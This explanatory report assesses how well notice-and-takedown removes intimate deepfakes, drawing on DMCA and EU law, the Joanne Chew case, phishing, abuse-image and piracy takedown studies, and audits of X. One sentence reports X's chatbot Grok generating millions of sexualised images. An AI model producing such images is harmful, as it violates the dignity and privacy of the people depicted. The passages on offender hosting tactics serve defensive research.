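# How well notice-and-takedown works against harmful AI-generated media

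## What is notice-and-takedown, and how can its success be measured?

Notice-and-takedown is a legal arrangement for removing unlawful material from the internet. A host, meaning any service that stores the material and can delete it, is not responsible for what its users upload until someone tells it about a particular item. It must then remove the item or else lose its legal protection or face a penalty. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, give the usual reasoning: no internet company can police everything its customers publish, so it seems unjust to hold one liable just because an unlawful file is on its service, yet nobody is better placed to delete the file. The United States adopted a version for copyright in 1998, and the European Union adopted a broader one in 2000. Deepfakes are now a problem for both. These are generated or altered images,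 video or sound that show a real person doing or saying something they did not.

### One case, from discovery to the last copies

Joanne Chew, an actor, found fake pornography of herself in 2024 when she searched for her own name. 404 Media's *I Want to Make You Immortal* covers the next ten months or so. A man who called himself Ron had put her face onto pornographic videos and was posting them on free pornographic video sites with her full name in the titles. Chew assumed there were only a few videos and did not pursue it. When she looked again around August, she found far more. At the peak, one of his albums held over 2,000 items, and he was also running several YouTube channels.

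Chew complained to YouTube. YouTube replied that it could not identify a violation of its privacy guidelines, although those guidelines cover synthetic content that looks or sounds like the person complaining. It pointed her to other procedures, including a copyright complaint. Later that month, Ron deleted the videos from the channel himself. In October a new username began posting on deepfake sites. In November two new accounts put videos back on YouTube, and someone uploaded old material to another site under Chew's Chinese name. By December other users were reposting it on tube sites. Chew sought help from Charles DeBarber, an online investigator, who sent reports and takedown notices. Much of the material is now gone, and a Google search for her name no longer returns pornographic sites, but some of the fakes are still online.

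A researcher who looked only at that YouTube channel, before the complaint and again a month later, would have recorded a successful takedown even though the host had rejected the complaint.

In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries about intimate images that someone made, took, shared or threatened to share without consent. Of those who had experienced such abuse, 30.9% had neither reported it nor told anyone. Microsoft's *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* (2024) describes a web form for reports that asks for the address of the page and the image, so victims must find each one before they can report it.

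The evidence on review and re-upload is thinner. In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 victim-survivors, who described opaque procedures, inconsistent replies and little meaningful action. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) went through the reporting pages of seven major platforms and also judged them opaque and inconsistent. Equality Now and the Sexual Violence Prevention Association interviewed survivors, all of whom had suffered repeated reposting. These interviews show how the process can fail, but the samples are too small and self-selected to estimate how often it does.

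### The legal forms

The most formal version of notice-and-takedown is section 512 of the US copyright statute, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. It offers hosts and search engines a safe harbour: they owe no damages for their users' copyright infringement provided they meet certain conditions, one of which is acting on valid notices. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the procedure:

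1. The copyright owner, or an agent, sends the host a signed notice that identifies the work and the infringing copy, with enough information to locate that copy. The sender declares a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and swears, under penalty of perjury, to have authority to act for the owner.
2. The host removes the copy or disables access to it "expeditiously". The statute sets no number of hours, and the Copyright Office expects large services to move faster than small ones.
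3. The host tells the uploader.
4. The uploader may send a counter-notice, which states under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. It must include a name, address and telephone number, and consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court.
5. The host restores the material between 10 and 14 business days later, unless the original complainant has by then gone to court.

The statute, in *Title 17* of the U.S. Code, also makes anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a notice or counter-notice liable for the resulting damage. Hosts must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. They don't have to comply with a notice, but a host that ignores one loses the safe harbour, which matters little to a site that expects never to face an American court.

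For someone in Chew's position, the larger difficulty is the first step, because only the copyright owner can send a DMCA notice. The owner of a photograph is normally whoever took it, so a person can send a notice for a selfie but usually not for a picture taken by a friend or a film studio. In face-swapped pornography, the footage of the body will often belong to a pornography producer and the pictures of the face to various photographers, so the person with the strongest reason to complain may own none of the material.

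Outside copyright, US law long imposed no general duty to remove content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars claims that treat an online service as the publisher of what someone else posted. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection applies even after the service has been notified of the content. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Test of Time* (2016) quotes the court's reasoning that liability upon notice "reinforces service providers' incentives to restrict speech". A host that risked a lawsuit over every complaint would have an incentive to delete posts rather than investigate. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that courts have used the immunity to dismiss claims for defamation, negligence and cyberstalking, among others. Intellectual property is one of a few exceptions, which is why the DMCA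 could operate alongside Section 230. The section also protects hosts that remove objectionable material in good faith, so platforms were always free to delete a deepfake, but they had no federal duty to do so at the victim's request. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 changed that for intimate images. RAINN's *How To Report & Remove Non-Consensual Intimate Images (NCII) Online* tells victims that platforms must now remove such images within 48 hours of a verified request.

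The EU instead set one rule for all illegal content. Under its e-Commerce Directive of 2000, a host is not liable for such content so long as it has no "actual knowledge" of it and, once it does, acts expeditiously to remove it or disable access. Hosts usually gain that knowledge through a notice. The Digital Services Act, applicable in full from 17 February 2024 according to Crowell & Moring's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA* (2024), keeps the rule, and van de Kerkhof's *To Host or Not to Host* reports that most lawyers read the exemption as unchanged. Such legal differences affect how quickly hosts remove content. Moore and Clayton observed that British hosts, which were liable for defamation once notified, removed defamatory pages fairly promptly, while the same text stayed up for a considerable time when someone republished it on an American site.

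All these rules apply to a particular item at a particular place. If Ron uploads the same video from a new account, the DMCA procedure starts again with a new notice. Notice-and-staydown is stricter: after one valid notice, the host must also keep the same material from coming back. This moves the work of searching from the victim to the host, but the host must then check everyone's uploads against a record of what it has removed. It usually does this with perceptual hashes, which are short codes that come out nearly the same for near-identical files. Staydown still covers only material that someone has already reported, so it doesn't cover a new fake of the same woman.

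### How harmful generated media travels

What a notice can achieve depends heavily on the route by which people meet the material.

Public posts on large platforms are the easiest to get removed, since the victim can see them and there is a company to contact. Search results are the next easiest. A search engine can de-index a page, which removes it from results but leaves it online, and that may be most of what matters to someone whose future employers will search for her name. Dedicated sites for deepfake pornography are harder, because they attract visitors with the material victims want removed. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domains of several such sites, a criminal remedy far beyond what a private notice can do.

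Victims may never see material shared in private messages and closed groups, and so cannot report it. Material also spreads from one platform to another. The fake nudes of Taylor Swift that spread on Twitter in January 2024 came from the message board 4chan and a Telegram channel, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. Removing the posts from Twitter did not affect 4chan or the Telegram channel.

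Phone calls fit the model worst. When a fraudster rings someone with a cloned voice, no host holds a copy to delete. Adverts are closer to public posts, but they involve a business relationship, so the victim sometimes knows whom to sue. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* describes a lawsuit by a lifestyle creator who had agreed to be a brand ambassador for the company EBY. She alleges that it used AI to make a deepfake of her and posted a video in which she appeared partly nude. Unlike Chew, who never learned who Ron was, she could identify the company she held responsible.

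### Six measures

"Does it work?" is too loose a question to test. Six quantities can be counted, or at least estimated.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Share found | Copies that a potential complainant has located, divided by all copies online |
| Share of reports acted on | Reported items that the host removes, divided by all items reported |
| Takedown delay | Time from posting to removal, or from notice to removal |
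| Rate of return | Removed items that reappear within a set period, divided by all items removed |
| Displacement | Growth of the same activity on other sites after one site removes it or closes |
| Share of wrongful removals | Lawful items removed, divided by all items removed |

The share of copies found is the hardest measure to establish, since nobody has a complete list of copies. To estimate such a share, Moore and Clayton borrowed capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It multiplies the totals from two separate searches and divides by the number of items found in both. They tried it on websites that recruited people to launder stolen money under the name of a company called Waller Truck. Two public lists together contained 18 such sites, spam emails to one of the researchers advertised 44, and 14 appeared in both sources. That gives 18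 × 44 ÷ 14, or about 57 sites, of which the public lists included roughly a third. The method assumes that the population is stable and the searches are independent. Moore and Clayton concede that their sites came and went. With deepfakes, the assumption of independence is more worrying. If both searches start from the victim's name, both will miss the copies that omit it, and the share found will look higher than it is.

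Measurements of delay need a stated starting point. Delay from notice measures the host's diligence, while delay from posting measures how long the public could see the material, including the months in which a victim like Chew did not know that it existed or how much there was. The choice of average also matters. Among 395 phishing sites (fake bank or shop pages that steal passwords) on free web hosting, Moore and Clayton found a median lifetime of zero hours, because most had gone before the researchers could visit them, and a mean of 47.6 hours, because a few lasted very long. Using a median that doesn't reflect those few may be tolerable for phishing, as an old page does little harm once the emails that advertise it stop, but an intimate image goes on doing harm for as long as anyone can find it. The calculation should also account for items that never come down, because averaging only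 completed removals makes the host look more effective than it is.

Measuring how often material returns requires deciding what counts as the same material. Moore and Clayton found that images reappeared within 24 weeks on 41% of the websites that a British hotline had reported for child sexual abuse material in 2007, but their data could not distinguish old pictures from new ones on the same site. A staydown rule would address the old pictures but mostly miss the new ones. Measuring displacement requires observing other sites before and after a takedown, which few studies manage to do. Soranet, a South Korean site for non-consensual sexual images, shows why this matters. According to *My body is not your Porn* (2026), closing the site did not dismantle the wider ecosystem of abuse.

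Counting wrongful removals requires a judgement about what is lawful, and the count varies greatly with the threshold used. WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016) summarises a study by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield of a sample of copyright requests, mostly to Google's web search. In 4.2% of the requests, the material plainly did not match the work in question, and 28.4% raised some doubt about validity. These figures don't measure wrongful removals, because a host may refuse a bad request. Many hosts in the study had never received a counter-notice, which might be a more direct sign of a mistake. That could mean that their removals were sound, or that uploaders did not want to give their home address and accept a lawsuit.

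### How the measures combine

A host can truthfully report that it accepts most complaints while most of the harm continues, because the stages multiply. Suppose 100 copies of a fake video would each draw 1,000 views if left alone, 100,000 in all. The victim finds and reports half of them. The host accepts 80% of those reports, so 40 copies come down. Each removal arrives in time to prevent half of that copy's views, which saves 40 × 500 = 20,000. Total views fall by 20%:

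0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20

If the host accepted every report, the reduction would rise only from 20% to 25%. Finding all the copies, with the other two figures unchanged, would raise it to 40%, and so would removing every copy in an accepted report before anyone had watched it. Re-uploads and displacement make the reduction smaller. If a quarter of the prevented views happen elsewhere instead, the original 20% falls to 15%.

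The example assumes that all copies are equally popular, but they seldom are. If the half that the victim finds attracted 90% of the views, the same acceptance rate and speed would cut total views by 36%. So if victims tend to find the prominent copies first, a study that counts copies can understate the effect of removal. Views are also an imperfect measure of harm. Chew still takes corporate jobs between acting work, and those often involve a background check, so one view by a potential employer could harm her more than a thousand by other people.

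## How well did it work on piracy, phishing and child abuse images?

Banks, publishers and child protection hotlines were sending takedown notices long before deepfakes existed, and researchers have measured how well many of them worked. The results vary widely. Around 2008, a fake bank page often disappeared within hours, while a website with images of child sexual abuse typically stayed up for weeks.

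### Who wanted the material gone

To explain that difference, Moore and Clayton collected data on how long several kinds of unlawful website stayed up in 2007 and early 2008. For ordinary phishing, they followed attacks on two brands owned by one e-commerce company and compared the company's list of fake sites with lists from other sources. This let them separate the fake sites the company knew about from those it had missed.

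| Type of site | Who sought removal | Sites | Mean lifetime (hours) | Median (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free web hosting, known to the brand owner | Brand owner | 240 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Phishing on free web hosting, missed by the brand owner | Not the brand owner | 155 | 114.7 | 29 |
| Phishing on hacked machines, known to the brand owner | Brand owner | 105 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Phishing on hacked machines, missed by the brand owner | Not the brand owner | 88 | 103.8 | 10 |
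| Phishing on fast-flux networks | Banks and other targets | 314 | 96.1 | 25.5 |
| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 696 | 222.2 | 24.5 |
| Recruitment of money launderers | Volunteers, as a low priority | 67 | 308.2 | 188 |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 2,585 | 719 | 288 |
| Illegal pharmacies on fast-flux networks | Apparently nobody | 82 | 1,370.7 | 1,404.5 |

On free web hosting, the fake pages that the company missed lasted about 27 times as long as the ones it knew about. The type of host and the offence were the same, so the most likely explanation is that no one had told the host about the missed pages. But this wasn't an experiment, and the missed pages may have been more obscure and so less likely to attract complaints from anyone else.

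The pharmacies are better evidence. Fast-flux hides a website behind a changing set of hacked computers, sometimes with new ones every 20 minutes. Shutting down any one computer achieves nothing, so the only practical remedy is to have the domain name suspended. Phishing sites and pharmacies both used fast-flux, yet the pharmacies lasted 14 times as long. Banks were pursuing the phishing sites, but Moore and Clayton found no sign that anyone was pursuing the pharmacies.

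A smaller case comes even closer to an experiment. In October 2007, criminals recruited people to launder stolen money through seven websites that impersonated a real firm, the Draper Investment Company. All seven went offline at about noon on 9 October, after an average of 40 hours online, apparently because the firm had acted. Eight days later, the same web design reappeared under the name of an invented company, Cronos Investment. With no real firm to object, the 12 Cronos sites lasted an average of 214 hours.

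Banks lost money to the laundering too, but they left these recruitment sites to volunteers. A bank that removed them would have borne the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit. Competition also hindered the removal of phishing sites. According to *Ethical Dilemmas in Take-down Research*, the companies that banks hired to remove these sites kept their lists of fakes from each other, so a site stayed up if only a rival of the bank's contractor knew about it.

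Moore and Clayton concluded that the incentives of whoever requests removal matter more than the available penalties or the technical tricks used to obstruct it. Phishing supports this conclusion well. No statute said what a phishing notice must contain or what would happen to a host that ignored one, and courts and police seldom took part. Hosts still removed the pages because they recognised the crime once someone pointed it out.

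But those hosts also had no reason to refuse. A free hosting company earns little from a fake bank page, and the owner of a hacked server is a victim too. The result therefore shows how well persistent complaints work on willing hosts. It is weaker evidence about unwilling hosts. The law may matter more for them, as the contrast between British and American hosts in defamation cases suggests.

Hosts that are willing to cooperate have since largely automated the process. Cloudflare, which provides hosting and security services to websites, received 258,592 phishing reports in the second half of 2025. It resolved 89% of them automatically, with a median time to action of less than an hour, according to its *H2 2025 Transparency Report*.

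### Why the worst material stayed up longest

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) was slow to come down, although it should have been the easiest case because almost every country bans it and hardly anyone defends it. Moore and Clayton obtained records from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline that takes reports of such images from the public. Of the 2,585 website domains reported in 2007, half still had the images after 12 days, and the images stayed up for 30 days on average. On 54 of the domains, the images had never come down by April 2008, after an average of 338 days online. Removed images also came back more often than phishing sites did. They reappeared on 41% of sites, while criminals reused about 22% of hacked phishing machines within 24 weeks.

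These figures probably understate the gap in exposure. The phishing times run from the earliest sign that a page existed, but the times for child abuse images run only from when someone reported the site to the hotline, which could be long after the images went up.

The delay came mostly from the route each report had to take. When the host was British, the IWF contacted it directly and expected removal within 48 hours. But 99.8% of the sites were abroad, according to Clayton's *Slow removal of child sexual abuse image websites*, a post on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. The IWF reported those sites to the British police, who told the police in the host's country, who might then have to find the right local force before anyone contacted the host. The IWF also informed the country's partner hotline, if there was one. About half of the sites were in the United States,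 where the partner hotline sent notices only to member companies.

Every step added time. The police also wanted to catch offenders, which can mean collecting evidence before the site disappears. The IWF told the researchers that it would be "treading on other people's toes" if it wrote to foreign hosts itself. Banks, copyright owners and volunteers did not share this concern and wrote to hosts in any country.

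The hotline's staff believed they had no authority to contact the host, and the people who did have it were busy with other work. "Incentives" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the problem, since the staff presumably cared about these images at least as much as a bank cares about its logo.

The police were also slower because they had less practice. For *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime* (2016), Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson interviewed 24 people who worked on takedowns and had removed roughly 1.3 million websites between them. Commercial takedown companies removed 78% of these and the police 0.23%. The researchers warn against ranking organisations by these totals, since some count every web address and others count whole sites. According to the interviews, experience matters because takedown companies learn how to approach each host. One host wants a support ticket, another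 prefers an encrypted list of addresses, and a third responds best to a phone call in Mandarin.

Project Arachnid, a later system run by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, lets a hotline contact hosts directly, as banks do. It automatically searches the web for known abuse images and sends removal notices to the companies storing them. The Centre reported that by 2025 the system had sent nearly 50 million notices to more than 1,500 providers in over 100 countries. The Centre's *Project Arachnid* (2021) gives a median removal time of under 24 hours, compared with 12 days in the 2007 data, though the slowest tenth of the images took more than 42 days to come down. The newer figure counts images and the older one websites, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge, but an improvement is what one would expect if going through the police had caused most of the delay.

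### The hosts that keep it available

Much of what remains is on file-hosting services, which store a user's file and create a link that anyone can open. In 2024, such services held 93% of the abuse material that the IWF found, according to *Uncovering and Overcoming Offender Tactics for Distributing Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Barker, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the Canadian centre.

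Project Arachnid detected 5.4 million images between 2018 and 2020, and nearly half were on a file-hosting service run by Free, a large French telecommunications company. Anyone could upload big files to it without an account. Free was largely unresponsive to removal requests, and files often stayed online indefinitely. In 2021 the centre published its findings, which the international press covered. Within days Free deleted every file the centre had reported, and from then on it accepted uploads only from its own internet customers. The EU's rule on actual knowledge had applied to Free throughout, but it took publicity to get all the reported files removed.

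Barker and colleagues then examined 93 lesser-known file hosts on which Project Arachnid had found abuse material. Between 2022 and 2024 they read each site's terms, opened accounts and uploaded a harmless picture. More than half (59%) of the hosts required an account, but all of those accounts were free and required no proof of identity. On 68% of the hosts, all three test uploads succeeded through Tor, a network that conceals a user's location. Most of the hosts appeared to do little or no moderation. Advertising appeared on 70% of the sites and 83% sold premium accounts, so the owners may have earned money from traffic to the abuse material.

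The study has no comparison group of similar hosts that stayed free of such material, so it can't show which of these traits attracts offenders. A second part of the research offers some evidence from posts on 15 offender forums. Members advised each other to avoid well-known services such as Dropbox and Google Drive, because some of these check uploads for abuse images and report them to the authorities. They also avoided hosts that might expose their identity. The risk of detection at upload put them off, and a notice sent later does not create that risk.

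"Bulletproof" hosts place almost no limits on content and do not cooperate with the police. Many operate from countries with weak laws on removal. But 63% of the 310,437 web addresses that IWF analysts acted on in 2025 led to servers in the EU, with many in Bulgaria and the Netherlands, according to Digital Watch's *IWF data shows 63% of global child abuse content hosted*. MLex's *EU hosts 63% of world's CSAM webpages, IWF says in 2025 report* (2026) reports that Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, blames the lack of a clear legal framework in the EU. She may be right, but a country's share of hosting also depends on how cheap and plentiful its servers are, and it doesn't measure how fast hosts respond.

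The hotline's experience suggests that some of these companies are merely uninformed. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Geographic Insights*, many providers have little idea how people misuse their services, and removal is faster once the hotline reaches the right person. A notice solves that problem, but someone has to pressure a host that already knows and doesn't mind, as the press did with Free.

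### Copyright notices by the billion

Copyright owners have tested notice-and-takedown on by far the largest scale. Google Search received 734 copyright notices between March 2002 and August 2005, according to a review by Erickson and Kretschmer. *The rise of the robo notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015) reports that it received fewer than 100 requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014. Between those years, copyright owners began using software that finds suspected copies and sends notices automatically. Google complied with 97.5% of requests, and people examined almost none of them in any depth.

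By 28 November 2026, the running total had grown to 21.3 billion web addresses, according to Van der Sar's *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*. Early and late figures aren't strictly comparable, because a single modern notice can list thousands of addresses. The 3.4 billion addresses added since early May came in 11.9 million notices, an average of nearly 290 per notice.

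A few senders produce most of these reports. Copyright owners reported over five billion addresses to Google in 2025, and one company, Link-Busters, sent more than 3.2 billion of them on behalf of book publishers. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google removed 54% of that year's addresses from its results. Another 35% had never been in its index, and Google blocks such addresses in advance so that they cannot appear later. It declined to act on about 3%, and most of the remainder were repeats of earlier reports.

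These numbers measure effort and are a poor guide to how much piracy is left, because Google only removes pages from its search results. In 2026 copyright owners reported about 84 million addresses at each of three domains belonging to Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books, and Google removed at least 90% of them for each domain. A site's operator can make publishers start again by registering another domain name.

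### What removal did to piracy

In *Clickonomics*, Lauinger, Szydlowski and colleagues (2013) measured whether notices made pirated files unavailable at the source. They collected links from two popular blogs that listed new films, music, books and software, then repeatedly checked, over a total of 12 months, whether 1.4 million of the linked files were still online at 50 file hosts. The data showed removals, but these didn't make the pirated works unavailable.

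Duplicate copies limited the effect of takedowns. On the larger blog, the researchers found nearly 1.4 million links for about 13,000 works, or about 105 per work. Uploaders often split large files into parts, so there were fewer complete copies than links, but a typical work still had many. A host could act on every notice it received and hardly affect anyone looking for a particular work.

Availability is a demanding test, because a publisher may gain from takedown even if some copies survive, as long as enough people fail to find one and buy the book. *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (Reimers, 2016) studied sales at RosettaBooks, an American publisher whose titles came under protection at different times. It used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a title's sales after protection starts with the change over the same period for titles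 without it. Sales of protected e-books rose by more than 14%. Most of the gain came from preventing casual infringement, and much less came from action against professional pirates.

That design works only if the timing of protection is unrelated to a book's prospects. Hardy, Krawczyk and Tyrowicz (2024), in *Internet "piracy" and book sales*, avoided the problem by assigning protection at random. Polish publishers supplied 239 recent or forthcoming titles, which the researchers matched into pairs or small groups of similar books. For the protected half, an anti-piracy agency searched for illegal copies and sent takedown notices for a year, repeating them whenever a copy returned. For the other half, it only counted the copies. The publishers did not know which books were protected.

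The notices clearly reduced the number of illegal copies. Research assistants who searched for the protected books found them less often, took longer, and often ended up on more obscure and riskier sites. Sales of the protected books were about 5% higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Book sales vary so much that the trial would have needed about 900 titles to detect a 10% effect reliably. It had 239, and illegal copies turned up for only 154 of them.

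Hardy and colleagues also combined their data with an earlier estimate from film piracy and estimated a gain of about 9%. They acknowledge that the earlier estimate, which was centred on 9.5%, largely determined this figure, so it adds little evidence. The sales result is best read as compatible with a modest benefit or none. It doesn't contradict Reimers, because e-books made up a much larger share of sales in her data, and an illegal file competes more directly with an e-book than with a printed book.

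Closing a whole site is a stronger measure than removing files one at a time, and researchers have studied two sudden closures. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me if You Can*, compared the browsing of 20,000 people in Germany and three other countries before and after the closure of Kino.to, a major source of unlicensed video streams in Germany. The closure did little to reduce unlicensed viewing or increase licensed viewing, mainly because users soon moved to other unlicensed sites. An earlier version, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, describes a significant but brief drop in piracy. The audience then spread over many more sites, which probably made the next closure harder. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found deepfake forums similarly resilient after the closure of MrDeepfakes, once among the best-known sites of its kind.

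The American authorities shut down Megaupload, one of the largest file hosts, on 19 January 2012, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. Brett Danaher and Michael Smith found that legal digital film sales rose. But Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017), in *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues*, compared films that had been on Megaupload with films that had not, and found that the average effect on cinema takings was negative. Only films that opened in many cinemas benefited. They suggest that people who watched pirated copies had been recommending smaller films to others who then paid to see them. Both results can be true because a pirated file is a closer substitute for a legal download than for a cinema visit.

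British court orders requiring internet providers to block pirate sites are more encouraging for enforcement. Blocking differs from takedown but also reduces supply. When providers blocked one prominent site, most of its users went elsewhere. After two later rounds, which covered 14 and 52 sites, piracy fell and legal viewing rose by roughly 7% to 12%, according to a study by Danaher and others that Hardy and colleagues summarise. Fewer people will keep looking for a working site after many have been blocked.

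### What a deepfake victim lacks

Removal was fastest where an organisation looked for new copies every day and wrote straight to the host. A bank has staff or a contractor to do this, and book publishers have Link-Busters. A private victim usually has to do it herself. She may not search until she has a reason to, and she must learn each host's procedure. Others can sometimes help. Much of the material about Joanne Chew came down after an investigator began sending notices for her, and Project Arachnid searches on behalf of victims who could never do it themselves. But Project Arachnid looks for images that analysts have already identified, which would not include a new deepfake.

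Expert help is less useful when the host doesn't want to comply. The owner of a hacked server loses nothing by deleting a phishing page, but a site devoted to deepfake pornography would lose the content that draws its visitors. A victim facing such a site is in roughly the same position as the Canadian centre was with Free, except that she is one person, and newspapers are unlikely to cover her case unless she is famous. She also can't act against dozens of sites at once, as the British courts did.

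A victim also needs more complete removal than a publisher does, because any remaining copy can still harm her. A publisher makes money if takedown notices persuade one reader in ten to buy the book, however many pirated copies remain.

A private person depicted in a fake may be in a better position than a film studio in one respect. Millions of people want a new film, and hundreds of them will upload it again. Most people who come across a fake of a private person weren't looking for it or had only searched for her name, so they are more like the casual readers in Reimers's study than determined pirates. Removing the search results and the most prominent copies could keep the fake from most of them. It won't stop the person who made the fake, who still has the files and may upload them again.

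## Do hosts remove intimate deepfakes when victims report them?

In 2024, University of Michigan researchers reported the same fake nudes to X (formerly Twitter) both as copyright infringement and as non-consensual nudity. X deleted them within about a day after the copyright reports but left them up for at least three weeks after the nudity reports. The researchers also studied the smaller websites that victims complain about most, which removed images slowly even after a copyright complaint.

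### The audit of X

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested X with generated nudes of five women who do not exist, because using real intimate images would have put the people in them at risk. They used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the faces matched nobody. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, with hashtags such as "#porn". After waiting at least ten days to give X a chance to find the images by itself, they reported all 50 posts through X's web forms.

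The reports came from accounts in the names of the invented women. For half of the posts, the woman said she owned the copyright in the photo, and for the other half, she said the photo showed her. In both cases, she added that she did not consent to the post and wanted it removed immediately.

| Outcome | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
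| Posts removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Mean time from report to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

X prohibited sexualised deepfakes in its published policy and promised to immediately and permanently suspend whoever first posted one. But it did not suspend or even warn the five accounts in the nudity group, and it did not reply to the women who reported them.

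X handled the copyright reports in batches and deleted all the pictures of each woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals were more like five decisions than 25 separate ones. Even with only five decisions in each group, chance alone would produce a split this clean less than once in 100 tries.

The cause of the difference is less certain. Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, quotes Qiwei Li, who led the study: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." X could have lost its safe harbour if it ignored the copyright notices, and no comparable federal duty then covered the nudity reports. But copyright claims are also easier to check. The complainant has to link to the original, so a reviewer can compare the two pictures. X allows consensual pornography, and a reviewer can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented.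 The nudity form also required official identification, which doesn't exist for an invented woman. Those difficulties might explain a refusal or a request for more information, but they don't easily explain why X didn't respond for three weeks.

X does remove some images under this policy. Candid.Technology's *DMCA flags lead to quicker removal of non-consensual adult images on X* gives the company's own count of more than 150,000 posts removed in the first half of 2024, but the removal rate can't be calculated without the number of reports. The audit's result of 0 removals out of 25 doesn't mean the rate was zero either. If X removed 11% of such posts and judged each report separately, about one in 20 audits of this size would still find no removals.

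The test posts also drew only about eight views each in three weeks, and X might respond sooner to a post that thousands of people see or that names a real person. The audit covered only one platform, and all five invented women were young and white.

The audit shows that X could delete an intimate image within a day, but reports succeeded only when the sender claimed to own the photo. Deepfake victims seldom own the photo, so most can't use this method.

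The audit's 2024 result is a poor guide to how X treats a report today. Platforms have had to comply with the Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule since 19 May 2026, according to the FTC (2026), which enforces it. The audit was published in a conference's proceedings in October 2026, but its data are from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated it in a published study since the law took effect. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* examined the reporting forms of 16 services but did not test whether they removed anything. X has also changed since the audit. In late 2025 its chatbot Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualised images within days of a new editing feature, according to the Applied Social Media Lab.

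### Copyright notices about smaller sites

The same group also studied copyright notices that real people had sent about intimate images. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 54,000 notices from 2012 to 2024, which listed over 85 million web addresses in total. The notices came from Lumen, a Harvard archive to which Google and some other companies forward the requests they receive.

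Most of the senders had a commercial interest. About 52,000 notices came from performers or their agents, who wanted to stop other sites from giving away material they sold on services such as OnlyFans. Only about 2,000 concerned private images, such as those a former partner had published. Hardly any notices concerned deepfakes. So the study is mainly evidence about how pornography sites respond to copyright complaints, and it is relevant to deepfakes only because they end up on similar sites.

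To measure removal speed, the researchers took 1,564 recent notices listing 70,502 addresses. If a notice listed more than 50 addresses, they followed a random 50. Every day for about four weeks in August and September 2024, they checked whether each page still loaded and whether Google still listed it. Some notices were already four weeks old at the start, so the researchers could estimate removal over 61 days.

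The researchers used survival analysis, which estimates how long things last when some of them outlast the study. For each day, they calculated the share of pages still online that stayed up until the next day. They then multiplied these daily shares to estimate what share of pages stay online for a week, a month or longer.

Hosts removed only 4.02% of the pages within 48 hours of the notice and about 47% within 61 days. Li and colleagues revised the paper in 2025. The new abstract, which concentrates on non-commercial requests, gives 5.39% within 48 hours and a median of more than 45 days. The first version has the fuller breakdown:

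| Measure | Commercial notices | Non-commercial notices |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 1,514 | 50 |
| Addresses listed | 67,019 | 3,483 |
| Gone from the host after about a week | 6.5% | 36% |
| Still on the host near the end | 53% (day 61) | 39% (day 50) |
| De-indexed by Google within a week | 31% | 87% |

Private images appear to have come down faster than commercial ones, but the evidence is weak because it comes from 50 notices and 269 observed removals. The share of private images still online fell from 95% to 64% between the fifth and sixth days, which looks more like one or two bulk deletions than hosts' usual practice.

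Li and colleagues counted a page as removed if it returned an error, redirected the visitor or contained words such as "page not found". If a moderator deleted a picture but left the rest of the forum thread in place, the page could still count as active, which would understate removals. A page that had only moved to a new address would count as removed, which would overstate them. The paper doesn't estimate the size of either error.

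### Why one statute gave 100% and 4%

In the audit, X hosted the images and received a DMCA notice for each one. In the larger study, the data on small sites came from DMCA notices sent to Google, and Li and colleagues had no record of whether anyone had also contacted the sites. Some hosts may have left pages up only because nobody had asked for their removal. The 4% figure is the share of pages that disappeared within 48 hours of a recorded complaint, which may have gone only to Google, so it doesn't measure how often hosts complied with notices.

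The archive probably also overrepresents hosts that are unwilling to remove images. Some people complain to Google and the host at the same time, but others turn to Google only after the host has refused. When a host deletes an image promptly, the victim has less reason to write to Google, and the case may never reach the archive. When victims had already complained to the host, the true delay was longer than the study could measure, because it counted from the later notice to Google.

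Many of the hosts were also much smaller than X and may have had less to fear from American copyright law. Li and colleagues examined 13 of the sites that drew the most complaints about private images. Twelve were small by the standards of the pornography industry, although even the least visited of the 13 had about 1.6 million visitors a month. Ten offered a way to send a copyright notice, but the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone read the notices.

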